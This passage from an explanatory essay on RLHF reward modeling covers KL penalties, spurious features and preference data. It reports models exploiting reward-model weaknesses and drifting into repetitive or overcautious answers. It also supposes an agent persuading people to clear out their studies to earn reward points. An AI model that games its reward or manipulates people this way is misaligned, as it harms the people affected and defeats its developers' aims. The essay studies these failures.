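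Developers of language models usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a language model at first recommends lending the car in 20% of cases where the sister can't drive, and recommends against it in the rest. If the reward model wrongly scores lending 2 points higher than not lending and β is 0.5, the odds of recommending it rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the probability rises from 20% to 93%. A stronger penalty would limit the damage, but it would also limit the benefit wherever the reward model is right.

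Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, report that answers usually improve early in such training, then get worse, for example more repetitive or overcautious, as the language model exploits weaknesses in the reward model. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that answers that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting model's answers in the internal space of their reward model. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which Guarini used for his moral cases, and suggest stopping training when too many answers are outliers.

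This would probably be less useful for a missed precondition. "Lend her the car" is a normal answer, and it is wrong only because of the details about the sister in the prompt. It would stand out only if the model's internal space separated sisters who can drive from sisters who can't, and it may not do so if the model's training never required that distinction.

An agent that can change its situation, like the planning systems in the rent example, can bring about the cases that its reward model misjudges, whereas a chatbot that gives a single answer can't choose its prompts. If the reward model gives points for a spare room even when nobody needs a bed, the agent could get those points by persuading people to clear out their studies.

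### Whether pretraining and more data fill the gaps

Optimists can reply that a reward model starts from a language model already trained on text about people who can't drive and about gifts the recipient already owns. Perhaps a few comparisons are enough to train the reward model to use this knowledge.

The perfect scores of explicit models on paraphrases support this reply, because those models relied on meanings the language model had learned beforehand. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also used the internal states of a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, and accuracy still fell when they broke the correlations in the training data. They trained only a small network on top, so training the whole model might have worked better. One of the three robot reward models was GPT-5 with instructions to analyse each video before scoring it, and it too kept rewarding the robot that spilled the nuts. Newer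 models have since overtaken both Llama 3 8B and GPT-5, and may do better.

Larger datasets help only if they contain the missing combinations. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, robots had to choose the larger of two cubes. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task hardly improved how models trained on choices alone did on the test with swapped colours. More varied tasks helped more. A model that used camera images and was trained only to pick up the larger cube was right 17% of the time after the swap, because it was choosing by colour. Adding one task in which the larger cube had the other colour made no difference, but with four tasks accuracy rose to 53%. Colour is a spurious feature, so this too is indirect evidence about preconditions.

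A more flexible model is only a partial answer, because it needs more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward model, which gives each answer a score, with a model that can represent any pattern of preferences between pairs, even circular ones. With 10 answers there are 45 pairs. If judges compare each pair 20 times, the flexible model learns each preference from 20 judgements, while the reward model can learn each answer's score from the 180 judgements that involve it. When scores do describe the preferences, the flexible model is therefore less accurate with the same number of judgements, and easier to exploit. By analogy, a model that allows any fact to be a precondition for any other needs more judgements than a model that adds up fixed weights.

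A model may need far fewer examples if they are carefully chosen than if they are meant to give general coverage. In the experiment on bold type, the misleading examples that compared a bold answer with an identical plain one made up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 500 pairs. The standard model favoured bold text 89% of the time with these examples and 49% without them. If so few pairs can teach a model a bias, a similar number might teach it a precondition, although one that users can express in many ways would presumably take more. Tian and colleagues likewise report that showing GPT-5 a modest number of videos of real failures brought its scores closer to people's, without retraining.

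Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating answers that differ in one feature and asking judges for their reasons, which is also how ReCouPLe tries to prevent confusion. To teach preconditions, developers would also have to vary the prompt, as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did with the stove when they trained calibrated features. A developer who thinks to ask about sisters who can't drive can fill that gap in an afternoon, but for disablers that no one on the team has thought of, she has to rely on what the language model has already learned.
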